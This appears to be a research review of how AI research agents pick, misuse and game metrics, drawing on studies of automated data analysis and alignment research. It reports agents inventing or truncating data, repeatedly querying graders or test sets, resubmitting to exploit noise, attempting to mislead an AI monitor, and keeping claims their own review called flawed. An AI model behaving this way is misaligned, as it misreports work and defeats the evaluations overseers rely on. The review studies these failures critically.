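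| Candidate chosen (by training and validation results) | Agent Laboratory: original | reversed | AI Scientist v2: original | reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | **49.0%** |

The AI Scientist v2 never chose the worst candidate in the original version, but chose it about half the time when that candidate had the best test score. Agent Laboratory's choices changed less. One difference between the systems is that Agent Laboratory scores each candidate separately, whereas The AI Scientist v2 compares all five at once.

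These choices are partly defensible. A model that does well in validation but badly on the test may have a bug or have overfitted the validation data, so a researcher who saw both scores would have reason to distrust it. But the researcher should then investigate or get new test data, because the best of several test scores tends to be too high.

The experiment doesn't show that either system was trying to mislead anyone. Letting the component that chooses the winner see the test scores makes this error more likely, whichever model is used. Developers could fix this by withholding the scores until after the choice.

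A system can also get a better score by changing the test data rather than the metric. In a separate experiment, the researchers put enough wrong labels in the data to limit honest accuracy to about 70% or 80%. They found no sign that either system had trained on the test data. But in four of 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported accuracies of 97% to 100% after using only part of the data or making up its own. The finished papers sometimes didn't mention this, and checking only their metrics would not have revealed it.

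### What happens when agents hold a stated belief

Two studies from 2026 had agents repeat the same data analysis many times and varied what the prompt told them to believe or look for. The agents chose statistical models and measures of social or medical quantities, not metrics for AI systems, but in both kinds of choice several options are defensible and can lead to different conclusions.

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, four disputed questions, including whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state. They gave each agent a short paragraph stating a belief on one side of the dispute and told it to analyze the data rigorously, but they did not tell any agent to reach a particular result. Each agent tried ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, saw the results of each round before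 starting the next, and then chose one of the 100 models to report. The researchers ran 20 agents for each belief on each question.

On all four questions, the reported results leaned toward the stated belief. For immigration, the researchers compared the agents with 42 human teams that had analyzed the same survey. The average estimates of the pro- and anti-immigration teams differed by 2.8 percentage points of welfare support per percentage-point rise in the immigrant share of the population. The agents' estimates differed by 2.0 points. When the researchers shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which removed any real relationship, the agents' estimates still differed by 0.8 points.

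Agents with opposite beliefs got nearly the same results in the first round, but the gap widened with each round and again when they chose which model to report. The logs include an example of how this could happen. Two agents ran a simple regression and found almost the same weak negative effect. The anti-immigration agent took it as evidence that immigration reduces welfare support. The pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries had distorted the result and added controls for them. Adding controls was reasonable, but the agent might not have done so if the first result had been positive.

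One of the choices, how to measure immigration, closely resembles choosing a metric. Researchers can use the stock of immigrants living in a country or the flow of new arrivals. Among the thousands of statistical models the agents tried, those using flows were much more likely to give a positive effect than those using stocks. The odds that a pro-immigration agent used flows were 2.2 times those for an anti-immigration agent. Both measures are customary, so a reader of the final report would have little reason to object to either.

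In another version of the experiment, Miao and colleagues specified the immigration measure and the outcome that every agent had to use, and the gap remained similar. The agents could still choose the sample, the controls and the type of model. This suggests that specifying only the metric in an AI evaluation may still leave an agent many ways to reach a preferred conclusion, although the researchers didn't test AI evaluations.

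The researchers checked whether the agents' analyses were simply bad. A different AI agent found no major methodological error in 137 of the 160 reports, and the results above come from those 137. Human reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics examined 40 of the analyses, with three reviewers assigned to each, and 31 passed by majority vote. But the reviewers agreed only weakly, scoring 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, so it's far from certain that all these analyses were sound. For each review, they also saw only a summary of one finished analysis, so they couldn't tell whether the agent had chosen it from 100.

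### When the estimates stay the same and the verdict changes

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) used the same immigration question and largely the same survey data, but a stated belief had little effect on their agents. They ran Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, 20 times each with three prompts. The first prompt was neutral. In the second, they told the agent that it believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. In the third, they told it to explore defensible approaches and "select the results that most closely align with the hypothesis".

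Each agent had to write a plan before analyzing anything, carry it out, and then decide whether the evidence supported the hypothesis. The number of runs out of 20 that ended in "support" was:

| Prompt | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 | 3 |
| Stated belief | 5 | 4 |
| Instruction to favor the hypothesis | **18** | 5 |

With the stated belief, the average estimated effect barely changed for either agent, and the small rise in "support" verdicts could be chance. With the instruction to favor the hypothesis, Claude Code's verdicts changed greatly but its estimates changed little. The share of its estimates that were negative and statistically significant, as the hypothesis predicts, rose only from 19% to 26%, so someone who looked only at the estimates would have missed most of the instruction's effect.

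The step that changed was the aggregation rule, which turns many estimates into a single verdict. One plan, for example, was to declare support if at least four of six outcomes showed a significant negative effect. Other rules can give a different verdict from the same estimates. In one of the runs with the third prompt, Claude Code declared support because 16 of 18 effects pointed in the predicted direction, a rule it introduced only after seeing the results. That agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because all the effects came from the same survey and many of them probably rise and fall together.

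Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change mainly to plans that had no rule for reaching a verdict. With the neutral prompt, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans stated such a rule. With the instruction to favor the hypothesis, only eight did, and at least ten of the 12 runs without a rule ended in support for the hypothesis.

Their own counts show that this can't be the whole explanation. Since 18 runs ended in support, at least six of the eight runs with a rule must have ended that way. With the neutral prompt, none of the 11 runs with a rule ended in support. Writing down a rule therefore didn't stop the prompt from affecting the verdict. More likely, the agent chose easier rules or stopped applying the ones it had written. The number of conclusions that quoted a rule from the plan fell from ten to two.

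Claude Code was following an instruction, so the result doesn't show that it would favor a hypothesis without one. Codex received the same instruction and mostly didn't change its verdicts, so a result from one agent may not hold for another. The risk for research is that a user's request for supportive evidence can determine a report's conclusion even when all its calculations are correct.

### Why the two studies disagree about beliefs

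A difference in procedure could explain why a stated belief mattered in one study but not the other. Miao and colleagues let agents see their results after every round and then pick one model to report. Alizadeh and colleagues made agents plan before seeing any results and averaged all the estimates from each run. In Miao and colleagues' study, the gap between agents given different beliefs was also close to zero in the first round, before they had seen any results. This suggests that a belief mainly affects how an agent responds to results that support or contradict it.

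Other explanations are possible. Miao and colleagues compared two opposite beliefs, which should produce a larger difference than comparing one belief with a neutral prompt. Alizadeh and colleagues told every agent that an earlier study had found no general effect, which may have made a null result seem like the safe answer. The studies also used different models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the first and Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in the second. Running the same agents under both procedures would show whether seeing the results first matters.

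Repeating an analysis with one agent is also a weak check on its habits. Alizadeh and colleagues compared the agents' statistical models with those of 20 human teams and found that each agent had strong defaults. Both agents controlled for national income per person in every model, while the human teams did so in 8% of theirs. Claude Code's main analysis usually put immigrant stocks and flows into the same model, which none of the 342 human models did. Codex usually kept them separate, and any two of its models shared far more choices than two human models did. Twenty runs of one agent can therefore agree because they share a default, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 20 independent researchers.

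## Observing complete research runs

In a complete project, the choice of metric is one of hundreds of decisions an agent makes, and nobody tells it that this one matters. The main evidence on how such projects go is AutoResearchEval, a collection of 800 runs. Fei and colleagues found metric misalignment in 545 of them (68.1%). It was the sixth most common of the 45 failure patterns in their catalogue and among the ten most common for every model. In most of the tasks, however, the agents never learned which metric the benchmark used, so the 68.1% is not a measure of how often agents choose badly.

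### How the runs worked

Fei and colleagues built the tasks from published papers in seven fields, including medicine, geophysics and materials science. In the 70 open-ended tasks, the agent had to design its own study without a target. In the other 30, it got an explicit target, either a computable metric or the best published result. The agent had four hours to plan the study, run code, write a paper and review it. In the open-ended tasks, it could also search the web. A run took 92 steps on average.

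Claude Opus 5 then judged each run. It could read the logs, code, data and final paper, and it could rerun calculations. It wrote up every problem it found, and a separate labeling step assigned each problem to one failure pattern or to none. The table covers three of the patterns and shows how many of each model's 100 runs had each one.

| Model | Metric misalignment | Experiment doesn't test the hypothesis | Invented results |
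|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 64 | 46 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 64 | 59 | 23 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67 | 50 | 29 |
| MiniMax M3 | 67 | 47 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 69 | 50 | 3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 69 | 49 | 6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71 | 60 | 6 |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 74 | 59 | 36 |

The models differed widely in how often they invented results, but hardly at all in metric misalignment. Claude Opus 4.8 had the fewest failures overall (1,396), yet it tied on metric misalignment with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which had about 1,700 failures. The highest and lowest rates of metric misalignment were 10 points apart, which is less than the gap of about 13 points that chance would typically produce if all eight models had the same true rate and the runs were independent.

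Fei and colleagues conclude that the failures come from the models, not the software around them. Their design can't really separate the two, because each model ran with only one software package, and six of the eight models used Claude Code.

Similar rates could mean that all the models have the same weakness. They could also mean that the tasks cause the mismatch, since a hidden metric is about equally hard for every model to guess.

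### The study of technology adoption

The paper's example of metric misalignment fits the second explanation. The task's target was a root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared error of a set of predictions, but Claude Sonnet 5 made no predictions. It studied how many small and medium-sized British firms use digital technology and reported a gap of 24 percentage points between neighboring size classes. The run scored 0.05 out of 1 and received no points for agreeing with the published conclusion.

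The judge found no dishonesty in this run. The agent did its calculations properly and replaced the assumed group sizes with the real ones. Fei and colleagues conclude that it executed the work soundly but used the wrong metric.

Their appendix also describes a run by GLM-5.2 on the same task, as an example of a different failure. GLM-5.2 modeled the barriers that keep small firms from adopting technology, and its report never mentions prediction either. The judge criticized the agent for abandoning the required target without saying so. But two models from different companies both took the task to be about adoption, so the task description probably suggested that reading. The judge also noted that the report never mentions defects or manufacturing, which suggests that the source paper predicted manufacturing defects. If the task description left that out, good judgment about metrics would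 not have been enough for an agent to choose the right one.

The task's exact wording would settle whether the agents saw the target, but none of the 100 task descriptions listed in the paper matches it. The appendix also leaves some doubt. It implies that runs with a score like 0.05 belong to tasks with a quantitative target, which agents could see in the 30 target-anchored tasks. But those tasks score an agent by its measured improvement over a reference, and this run was marked on whether it agreed with a published conclusion, so its task was probably open-ended.

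### Could the agents have known the metric?

In the open-ended tasks, the prompt did not name the required metric. A language model had divided each source paper into seven fields, and the agent saw only two of them. The field that named the measured quantity was part of the hidden answer. The instructions told the agent to report "the paper's OWN quantity" but did not identify the paper.

The judge did see the hidden quantity and had to list it in its report next to the quantity the agent had used. It had instructions to look for "observable mismatch", in which an agent correctly computes a plausible quantity that isn't the one the benchmark scores. The judge could therefore mark a defensible choice as an error because the original researchers had chosen differently.

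Fei and colleagues say they report the two kinds of task separately, but their failure counts combine them, so it is unclear how the 545 misaligned cases divide between the 240 runs with a visible target and the 560 open-ended runs. The misalignment rate in the open-ended runs must be between 54% and 97%. The lower figure assumes that all 240 runs with a target were misaligned, leaving 305 cases among the open-ended runs, and the higher figure assumes that none were.

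The true figure is probably closer to 97%, because an agent that knows how the benchmark will score it has little reason to use another metric. But if nearly every open-ended run counts as misaligned, we can't use the label to identify which agents chose sensibly.

Some agents did find out what the original researchers had measured. Claude Sonnet 5, working on a question about trade, found the source paper online. It noted that the researchers had used an index of comparative advantage, which measures how strongly a country specializes in exporting a product. It called this "a well-defined, replicable design" but measured China's share of the value added instead. In another run, Qwen3.7 Max read the source paper on diagnosing worn batteries and acknowledged that its method worked, but studied a different question.

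These runs are better evidence of poor judgment, because the agents knew of a suitable measure and didn't use it. The judge found a broader pattern in 33.9% of runs, where the agent found relevant knowledge but didn't apply it to its design. Most of those cases may not involve metrics. The trade study also got full marks because its conclusion pointed in the same direction as the published one, so the score didn't reflect the change in metric.

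The count of 545 may also miss some errors. In one medical task, the target was a hazard ratio, which compares how quickly an event such as a heart attack occurs in two groups. Calculating it requires knowing when each event happened. Gemini 3.5 Flash simulated patients with only a yes-or-no outcome and compared classifiers by ROC area, precision-recall and Brier score. It seems to have used customary metrics instead of the right one, although here too the target was hidden. The paper cites this case as an example of a different pattern, experiments that don't test their hypothesis.

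### How reliable the judge was

To check the judge, three experts labeled 50 of the runs. They revised the definitions over five rounds, until their chance-corrected agreement reached 0.85. The judge's agreement with the experts was 0.75. It found 81% of the failures the experts had marked, and about 85% of the failures it marked matched theirs.

These are averages over all 45 patterns, and Fei and colleagues don't report how well the judge did on each one. If the averages held for metric misalignment, its rate by the experts' standard would be about 72%. If instead only 60% of the cases the judge flagged were real and it found 90% of the real ones, the rate would be about 45%.

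The averages also fit poorly with the full results. If they pool every decision on the 50 runs, the judge marked about 10 patterns per run in that sample, compared with about 16 per run over all 800 runs. Either the sample was unusual or the judge was stricter with agents in the main study.

The counts may be inflated because the judge was told to list 25 to 40 problems per run. A program normally rejected any report with fewer than 28 problems, or with fewer than three in the planning stage, which includes metric misalignment. After a rejection, the judge had to find at least five more. As safeguards, the judge also had to describe the run's strengths and support its criticisms with evidence such as a line in the log, and it could list fewer problems for very limited runs. But a judge that needs three planning problems will probably find them even in a well-planned study, and a difference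 from the hidden metric is easy to list. The experts used the same rubric, so their agreement with the judge doesn't rule out inflation.

The 68.1% is therefore best read as a rough measure of how often agents measured something other than what the benchmark required, and as weak evidence of how often they chose a metric that didn't fit the question they were working on. AutoResearchEval also can't show why an agent chose its metric, because every agent got the same instructions. The experiment that varied the order of two metrics was better suited to showing why.

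### Runs in which the agent knew the metric

An agent that knows how the benchmark will score it can still pursue the wrong thing. In the run that scored −12.1 on one of six problems, for example, the agent knew that its result would be the mean of the six. That problem was about fluid seeping through porous material. On the first attempt it scored −56.5 and the mean was −10.04. Raising its score to −15.7 on the second attempt lifted the mean to −3.24, so the agent had already seen how much this one problem affected its result.

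Once its score on the fluid problem reached −12.1, the agent decided that the data allowed no further progress. It instead improved its score on a problem it had already won, from +0.38 to +0.79. Raising the fluid score from −12.1 to about −11.7 would have increased the mean by the same amount.

The agent may have been right that it could not improve further on the fluid problem. But it was losing on another problem, where its score stayed at −2.38 across seven attempts. It mistook this loss for a win, so its log lists five wins instead of four. Matching the reference on that problem would have raised the mean by 0.40, more than five times what the agent gained. Fei and colleagues file this run under missing baselines and comparisons, which hardly describes the mistake. This is another reason not to rely too heavily on the counts for single patterns.

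Another agent had the right metric but used the test data to maximize it. GLM-5.2 was training classifiers on three datasets and had access to the service that graded its predictions. It wrote a script that submitted predictions with many different thresholds and kept whichever gave the highest accuracy on the hidden test. The log records 128 calls to the grader, and one of the final thresholds was 0.99992. The judge criticized the process but marked the result as valid. Any advantage over the published result is hard to interpret, because the best of many variants tends to score above its true accuracy.

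A bug can make the values of a well-chosen metric wrong without changing how models rank. Qwen3.7 Max had to report the root-mean-square error of a weather model's five-day forecasts. Its code divided by the number of latitudes (121) instead of the number of longitudes (240), which inflated every error by a factor of √(240/121), or about 1.41. The agent reported 37.9 meters instead of about 26.9. The inflation was the same for every forecasting model it tested, so their ranking was still correct. A poorly chosen metric is often more harmful than this kind of bug, because it can reverse the ranking even when every number is calculated correctly.

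The way an agent expresses a difference can also mislead. DeepSeek V4 Pro compared two programs for detecting objects in images, with mean average precisions of 0.015 and 0.150. It led its report with a 9.8-fold improvement and argued that the relative comparison was the reliable finding. The arithmetic is correct, but neither program was usable, and the ratio alone doesn't show that.

### Changing the metric after seeing the result

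The log of another Qwen3.7 Max run shows an agent replacing its metric partway through. The agent was simulating how people and AI could share the work of processing archives, and its first simulation went against its hypothesis. It then decided the metric was flawed, since AI working alone won only because it was 8.5 times as fast. It designed a new metric with a minimum standard of quality and began to rebuild the simulation around it.

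The objection was reasonable, because a measure that rewards speed and ignores quality would be a poor way to judge archival work. But the agent raised it only after an unexpected result, and we can't tell from one run whether it would have been as critical of a favorable one. The new simulation was too slow, and the run ended without an answer. If the simulation had finished, a report that described only the second metric would have looked normal.

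The most common failure in the study, found in 82.5% of runs, was that the agent identified a serious flaw in its final review but did not correct it. In one run, an agent predicted the energy used for heating and cooling buildings, and reported that a simple model had 22.4% less error than a neural network. But the neural network's predictions were only slightly better than always guessing the average. The agent called its headline finding "uninterpretable" in its own review, yet still opened the abstract with it. Better knowledge of metrics would not have helped much in a case like this, because the agent had already worked out what was wrong.

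### Other studies of complete projects

*DSAEval* (2026) tested 13 models on 641 data science problems. Judge models scored each agent's reasoning, code and final result, which were weighted 30%, 30% and 40% in the overall score. Stronger models did better overall, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 scoring 8.16 and the much smaller Ministral 3 14B scoring 5.18. The models did well on ordinary data analysis but worse on images, text and clustering.

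None of the three scores measures the choice of metric alone. The reasoning score covers whether the agent's methods suited the problem, so a bad metric might lower it, but so would many other mistakes. An agent that scored 4 for reasoning and 9 for both code and results would still get 7.5 overall, more than Gemini 3 Pro's 7.31. But a bad metric should also lower the results score, if the judge notices it.

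The judge might not notice, because the reference answers came partly from popular notebooks. The researchers collected textbook examples and the most popular public notebooks from Kaggle, a site for data science competitions, and used GPT-5 and Grok-4 to turn them into questions and answers. People then checked the selection. Popular notebooks are a good source of working code, but one would also expect them to use customary metrics. The judges could accept a method that differed from the reference, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

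"Into the Unknown", a study by Carnegie Mellon University with US national laboratories, examined complete papers written by AI. According to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026), the researchers found integrity defects in 114 of 135 papers (84%). No paper met all the criteria set by scientists, and only three of the nine agents produced a paper that passed the integrity review.

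This 84% shouldn't be compared directly with the 68.1% from AutoResearchEval, because an integrity defect is a much broader category than a poorly chosen metric. Invented data and a metric that doesn't fit the question can each occur without the other. The fact that three agents had a passing paper suggests that agents differ in integrity, as the models in AutoResearchEval did in how often they invented results. It doesn't show whether agents also differ in how well they choose metrics.

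Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, tested models on its staff's work and graded them by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised all of their work if a person had submitted it. The models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than on open-ended ones. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

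In one of those experiments, GPT-6 Astra misinterpreted missing results. It set the token budget (the amount of text a model could produce) too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. If a model gets 70% of its finished answers right but 22% of its runs return no answer, counting those runs as failures lowers its score to 55%. The same kind of error made one agent scaffold look worse than another on a public leaderboard, but here a more capable agent made it while designing the experiment itself.

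The next round of tests, reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), included newer versions of both leading models. None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, which averaged 65%, even though the two are roughly level on Epoch's general index of AI ability, so general ability is an imperfect guide to how well a model does this kind of work. The averages cover skills as different as graphic design and planning research, so they can't show whether Fable 5.2 also chooses metrics better. On research tasks, the models tended to stick with their first attempt and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so asking a model to compare its choice of metric with a person's may not be a reliable check.

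## What metric errors could do to automated alignment research

In automated alignment research, AI agents do most of the work of making AI systems safe and faithful to human intent. A poor metric there could lead a developer to release a dangerous model in the belief that it is safe. Nobody can measure safety directly, so researchers or agents choose a proxy, such as how often a model misbehaves in a set of test scenarios. Agents might then try many training methods and keep the ones that improve the proxy. When someone combines the results, which share the proxy's flaws, the large number of favorable ones could make the developer more confident that the model is safe.

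### A fix that halves the average

Suppose a model misbehaves in 4% of trials in each of 20 test scenarios. An agent finds a training method that cuts the rate to 0.5% in 19 of them but raises it to 30% in the other. The average rate falls to (19 × 0.5% + 30%) / 20, or about 2%, so the agent can truthfully report that it has halved misbehavior on the test.

| Summary of the 20 scenarios | Before | After |
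|---|---|---|
| Mean rate | 4% | **2.0%** |
| Median rate | 4% | **0.5%** |
| Highest rate | **4%** | 30% |

The mean treats every scenario as equally common and equally serious. If the last scenario makes up more than about 12% of real use, the fix increases misbehavior overall. If the scenarios are equally common but misbehavior in the last one is more than about 2.6 times as harmful as in the others, the fix increases total harm. A scenario in which the model can disable its own monitoring would easily pass that threshold.

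Reporting only the highest rate would cause a different problem, because that rate is noisy. With 25 trials per scenario and a true rate of 4% everywhere, there is about an 80% chance that at least one scenario will show 12% or more. An agent would do better to look for scenarios that seem to have become worse and run more trials in those.

If nine other agents then test variants of the fix on the same scenarios and report the mean, the developer will have ten favorable results that all hide the same failure.

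Averages can also hide errors that cancel out. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026) gives an example from research on benchmark contamination, where a model has seen test questions in training. Researchers try to undo the effect, then compare the model's average score with that of an uncontaminated model. If the treated model scores 10 points too high on half the questions and 10 points too low on the other half, the average gap is zero, even though the treatment hasn't restored the right score on any question. The average absolute gap per question is 10 points.

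### Performance gap recovered

Anthropic's first large study of automated alignment research used a metric called "performance gap recovered". It comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), which studied a small-scale version of a future problem: people may have to supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. In the experiment, a weak model takes the place of the human supervisor and labels the training data for a stronger model. If $w$ is the weak model's accuracy, $s$ is the strong model's accuracy after training on the weak model's labels, and $c$ is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels, then

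$$\text{performance gap recovered} = \frac{s-w}{c-w}$$

A score of 0 means the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it did as well as if it had learned from correct labels. In the 2023 experiments, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks when it learned from a GPT-2-level model.

Because the gap is the denominator, the ratio becomes unstable when the gap is small:

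| Weak model | Strong model, correct labels | Strong model, weak labels | Gap recovered | If the strong model with weak labels scored one point higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 70% | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 78% | 80% | 79% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 79% | 77% | 3.00 | 2.00 |

On a test of 1,000 questions, the standard error of $s$ alone is 1.3 to 1.4 points. This gives the ratio a standard error of about 0.07 in the first row but 0.64 in the second, where the result could be anywhere from no recovery to full recovery. In the last row, the weak model happened to beat the supposed ceiling, so the worst of the three models gets a score of 3, and improving it lowers the score.

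*Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats the ratio as invalid in such cases. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) calculates it for several weak models and concludes that the differences between them are uninformative.

The choice of denominator can also make similar scores look far apart. *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (2026), which is about errors in chains of AI agents, uses a similar ratio with two different denominators. Its ratios of 0.368 and 0.221 came from accuracies of 20.8% and 19.2%.

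Even with a large gap, the ratio doesn't show whether weak supervision was worth using. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) adds a comparison with the same strong model trained only on the few correct labels available. Suppose that model reaches 74% in the case in the table's first row. Weak supervision recovers half the gap but still does worse than the simpler method, so researchers could reach opposite conclusions about it depending on which metric they chose.

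### Nine agents with one score to raise

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) asked agents to find better ways of training a strong model on a weak model's labels. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel, sharing findings and code. The weak and strong models were small open models with a substantial performance gap between them, which avoids the worst instability of the gap-recovered ratio. The main task was to predict which of two chat responses people prefer. The agents had no access to the correct labels, but they could send predictions to a server as often as they liked, and it returned the gap recovered.

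Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents recovered 0.97 of it in five days, using 800 hours of combined agent time and about $18,000.

The 0.97 probably overstates how well the method works, because the agents kept the best of many scores on the same test data. Wen and colleagues write that unlimited submissions essentially turned the test set into a validation set. Results on other tasks are therefore more informative. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on checking math answers and 0.47 on checking code, the latter about twice the human baseline. The second-best method recovered 0.75 on math but made results worse on code.

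A trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system gained only 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Wen and colleagues say the method tested had recovered 0.78 of the gap, although Anthropic describes it as the agents' most effective. The trial therefore doesn't show how the method that recovered 0.97 would have done.

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On math, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each question was usually correct, so it skipped the weak teacher and had the strong model choose that answer. On code, agents ran the programs to find out whether they worked. Some tried many random seeds and kept the luckiest result, and some used the server's feedback to work out correct labels. The researchers had tried to make the tasks hard to game, but none of them predicted these exploits, and when they blocked some,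 the agents found others. The researchers disqualified the entries they caught.

Choosing the most common math answer does produce accurate predictions, but the study was about learning from a weak supervisor, and accuracy doesn't show whether a method learned from one. The test on unfamiliar data didn't reveal this problem. High-scoring methods that relied on such patterns in math and code also did well on the harder problems the researchers had set aside, presumably because those problems had the same patterns. Limiting submissions helped only when agents were allowed about ten for hundreds of hours of work. With any more practical limit, the agents used their submissions more carefully, and the limit didn't help.

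### Fixing ten measurable failures

A larger study followed in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner used agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to develop training methods against ten kinds of misbehavior, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours, training small open models for about 30 minutes per attempt.

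Their metric has the same form as the gap recovered. For each of three to five benchmarks, it measures how much of the distance between the untrained model's score and a perfect score a method closes. The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, so it is zero if the score on any benchmark fails to improve. Under this rule, the fix that halved average misbehavior in the 20 scenarios would score zero.

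The researchers also excluded benchmarks on which the untrained model already scored above 0.9, because those left little room for improvement. Even at a score of 0.9, the standard error with 200 test examples is 2.1 points, or 21% of the gap to a perfect score.

They took several other precautions. The agents submitted trained models rather than predictions and never saw the test examples. An AI monitor read the code before each training run, and the agents had to describe each method before seeing its result. The evaluator rejected methods that significantly reduced scores in general knowledge, math or instruction following. One benchmark for each problem stayed hidden from the agents.

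The best methods closed between 26% (sycophancy) and 96% (exploiting flawed goals) of the gap. For all ten problems, the top method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark, and it usually did so in Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor holds invented conversations with a model to bring out misbehavior. These two results are much better evidence than the April score because the agents had not optimized against either test.

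Chen and colleagues also tested a narrower metric by giving a team of agents only one benchmark for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the material a model is processing. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt injection benchmarks, it widened the gap by 11.9% and closed 2.0% of it, respectively. Three more teams each optimized one benchmark for refusing harmful requests, and on average their gains did not carry over to the other benchmarks.

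Those three teams' results show how a model can get a better safety score without getting better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. On one benchmark, methods that failed a separate check for refusing harmless requests closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for methods that passed. One model that failed the check answered only 6% of harmless requests. An agent that reported only the safety benchmark would have ranked such models near the top.

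The separate checks have limits too. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten main runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Every method still passed the check, which uses 200 prompts and catches only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. If rises and falls were equally likely and the runs were independent, all ten scores would fall by chance only about once in 1,000 times. The runs are only partly independent, since some share a target model and all use the same prompts, but the pattern suggests a real decline that no single test could confirm. Chen and colleagues accept that the check rules out a collapse but doesn't show that capability is unchanged.

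For larger models, the researchers scored ten kinds of misbehavior at once and had to change the aggregation rule. The untrained models already behaved well on most of them, so a single one that failed to improve could easily have reduced the geometric mean to zero. If $k$ of $n$ kinds improve and $c_i$ is the share of the gap closed on each of those, the new score is

$$\frac{k}{n}\left(\prod_{i=1}^{k} c_i\right)^{1/k}$$

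This rule fixes one problem but creates another by scoring a kind of misbehavior that gets much worse the same as one that doesn't change. The fix in the 20 scenarios closes 87.5% of the gap in 19 of them, so it would score 0.95 × 0.875, or 83%, instead of zero. The researchers added a separate check that rejects any method that makes any kind of misbehavior significantly worse. An agent that copied the formula without the check could accept such a method.

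A better score on the benchmarks didn't always mean better behavior in Petri. One deception method with a small positive score got 8.1 on Petri's scale, where lower is safer, which was worse than the untrained model's 7.5. The winning method got 5.7, about the same as a method from the middle of the ranking (5.4). Four methods for each of two problems are too few to show that gains near the top of the ranking are worthless.

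The comparison with human researchers also depends on the metric. Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours on each idea but could not revise it after seeing results. On deception, Anthropic compares the agents' 85%, an average over several runs, with 20% for the average human idea. It also says that the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human one. The first comparison sets the best of many agent attempts against an average of six human ideas, which makes the agents look more than four times as good as people. In Chen and colleagues' results, the only human idea for reducing power seeking closed 23% of the gap on safety alone, but its official score was zero because it failed a capability check.

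The agents still tried to game the metric. An AI monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent retrained or resubmitted essentially the same method to get a higher score by chance. In other attempts, the agent imitated the format of the benchmarks or tried to mislead the reviewer. Only the reruns worked, and none of the methods reported as winners came from cheating. The true rate may be higher, because the count includes only what the monitor detected and the monitor was the same model as the agents.

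### Three runs at Arcadia Impact

Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organization, examined three of its own automated research projects in detail. In each, four to six Claude agents worked for hours and submitted their findings to a leaderboard, which scored them on a hidden evaluation. Besides reading the logs, the researchers copied an agent's conversation partway through and asked the copy what it was trying to do. An AI judge then rated how well the stated goal and the agent's behavior matched the researchers' intent. An agent could lie, but the answers helped the researchers find parts of the log worth reading.

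In one project, agents had to teach a model invented combinations of concepts while keeping its other preferences coherent. The score rose steadily, and the human researcher thought the run had gone well. Questioning showed that one agent had dropped its own work to copy a competitor, and another had stopped using the public evaluation and was optimizing against the hidden one. A third had decided that the hidden score was mostly noise and made more than ten nearly identical submissions, hoping for a lucky result. These episodes didn't ruin the run, but they weren't visible in the rising score.

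In the most successful project, agents had to train a model to have a hidden behavior that would survive later training, which is useful for testing whether safety methods can remove such behavior. The first attempts already got the highest possible score, so the metric could no longer measure improvement. The agents designed harder tests of their own and used them to improve their methods. The resulting behavior wasn't removed by ordinary further training. When Arcadia repeated the project with one fewer agent, the agents again noticed the problem and built stronger tests.

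Arcadia's explanation is that the agents were free to pursue the purpose of the task once they could no longer raise the score. That is plausible, but both runs used the same task, and useful, harder versions of it may have been easy to create. Running the same task with a metric on which agents could keep raising their score would test the explanation. The result shows that agents can sometimes recognize a useless metric and replace it with a better one without being told to. But as the run went on, the agents described their work in increasingly obscure language, which made their new tests harder for people to check.

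The remaining project had the vaguest goal. The agents had to write a blog post arguing that AI safety researchers were adopting their opinions from Claude, and a language model scored the post. After about 150 submissions, the post's content had barely changed. The agents had worked out that the judge's scores were noisy, and they kept resubmitting the same text to get a higher score. When the researchers asked them to do better research, they mostly kept trying to raise the score. A second run with a different model went much the same way.

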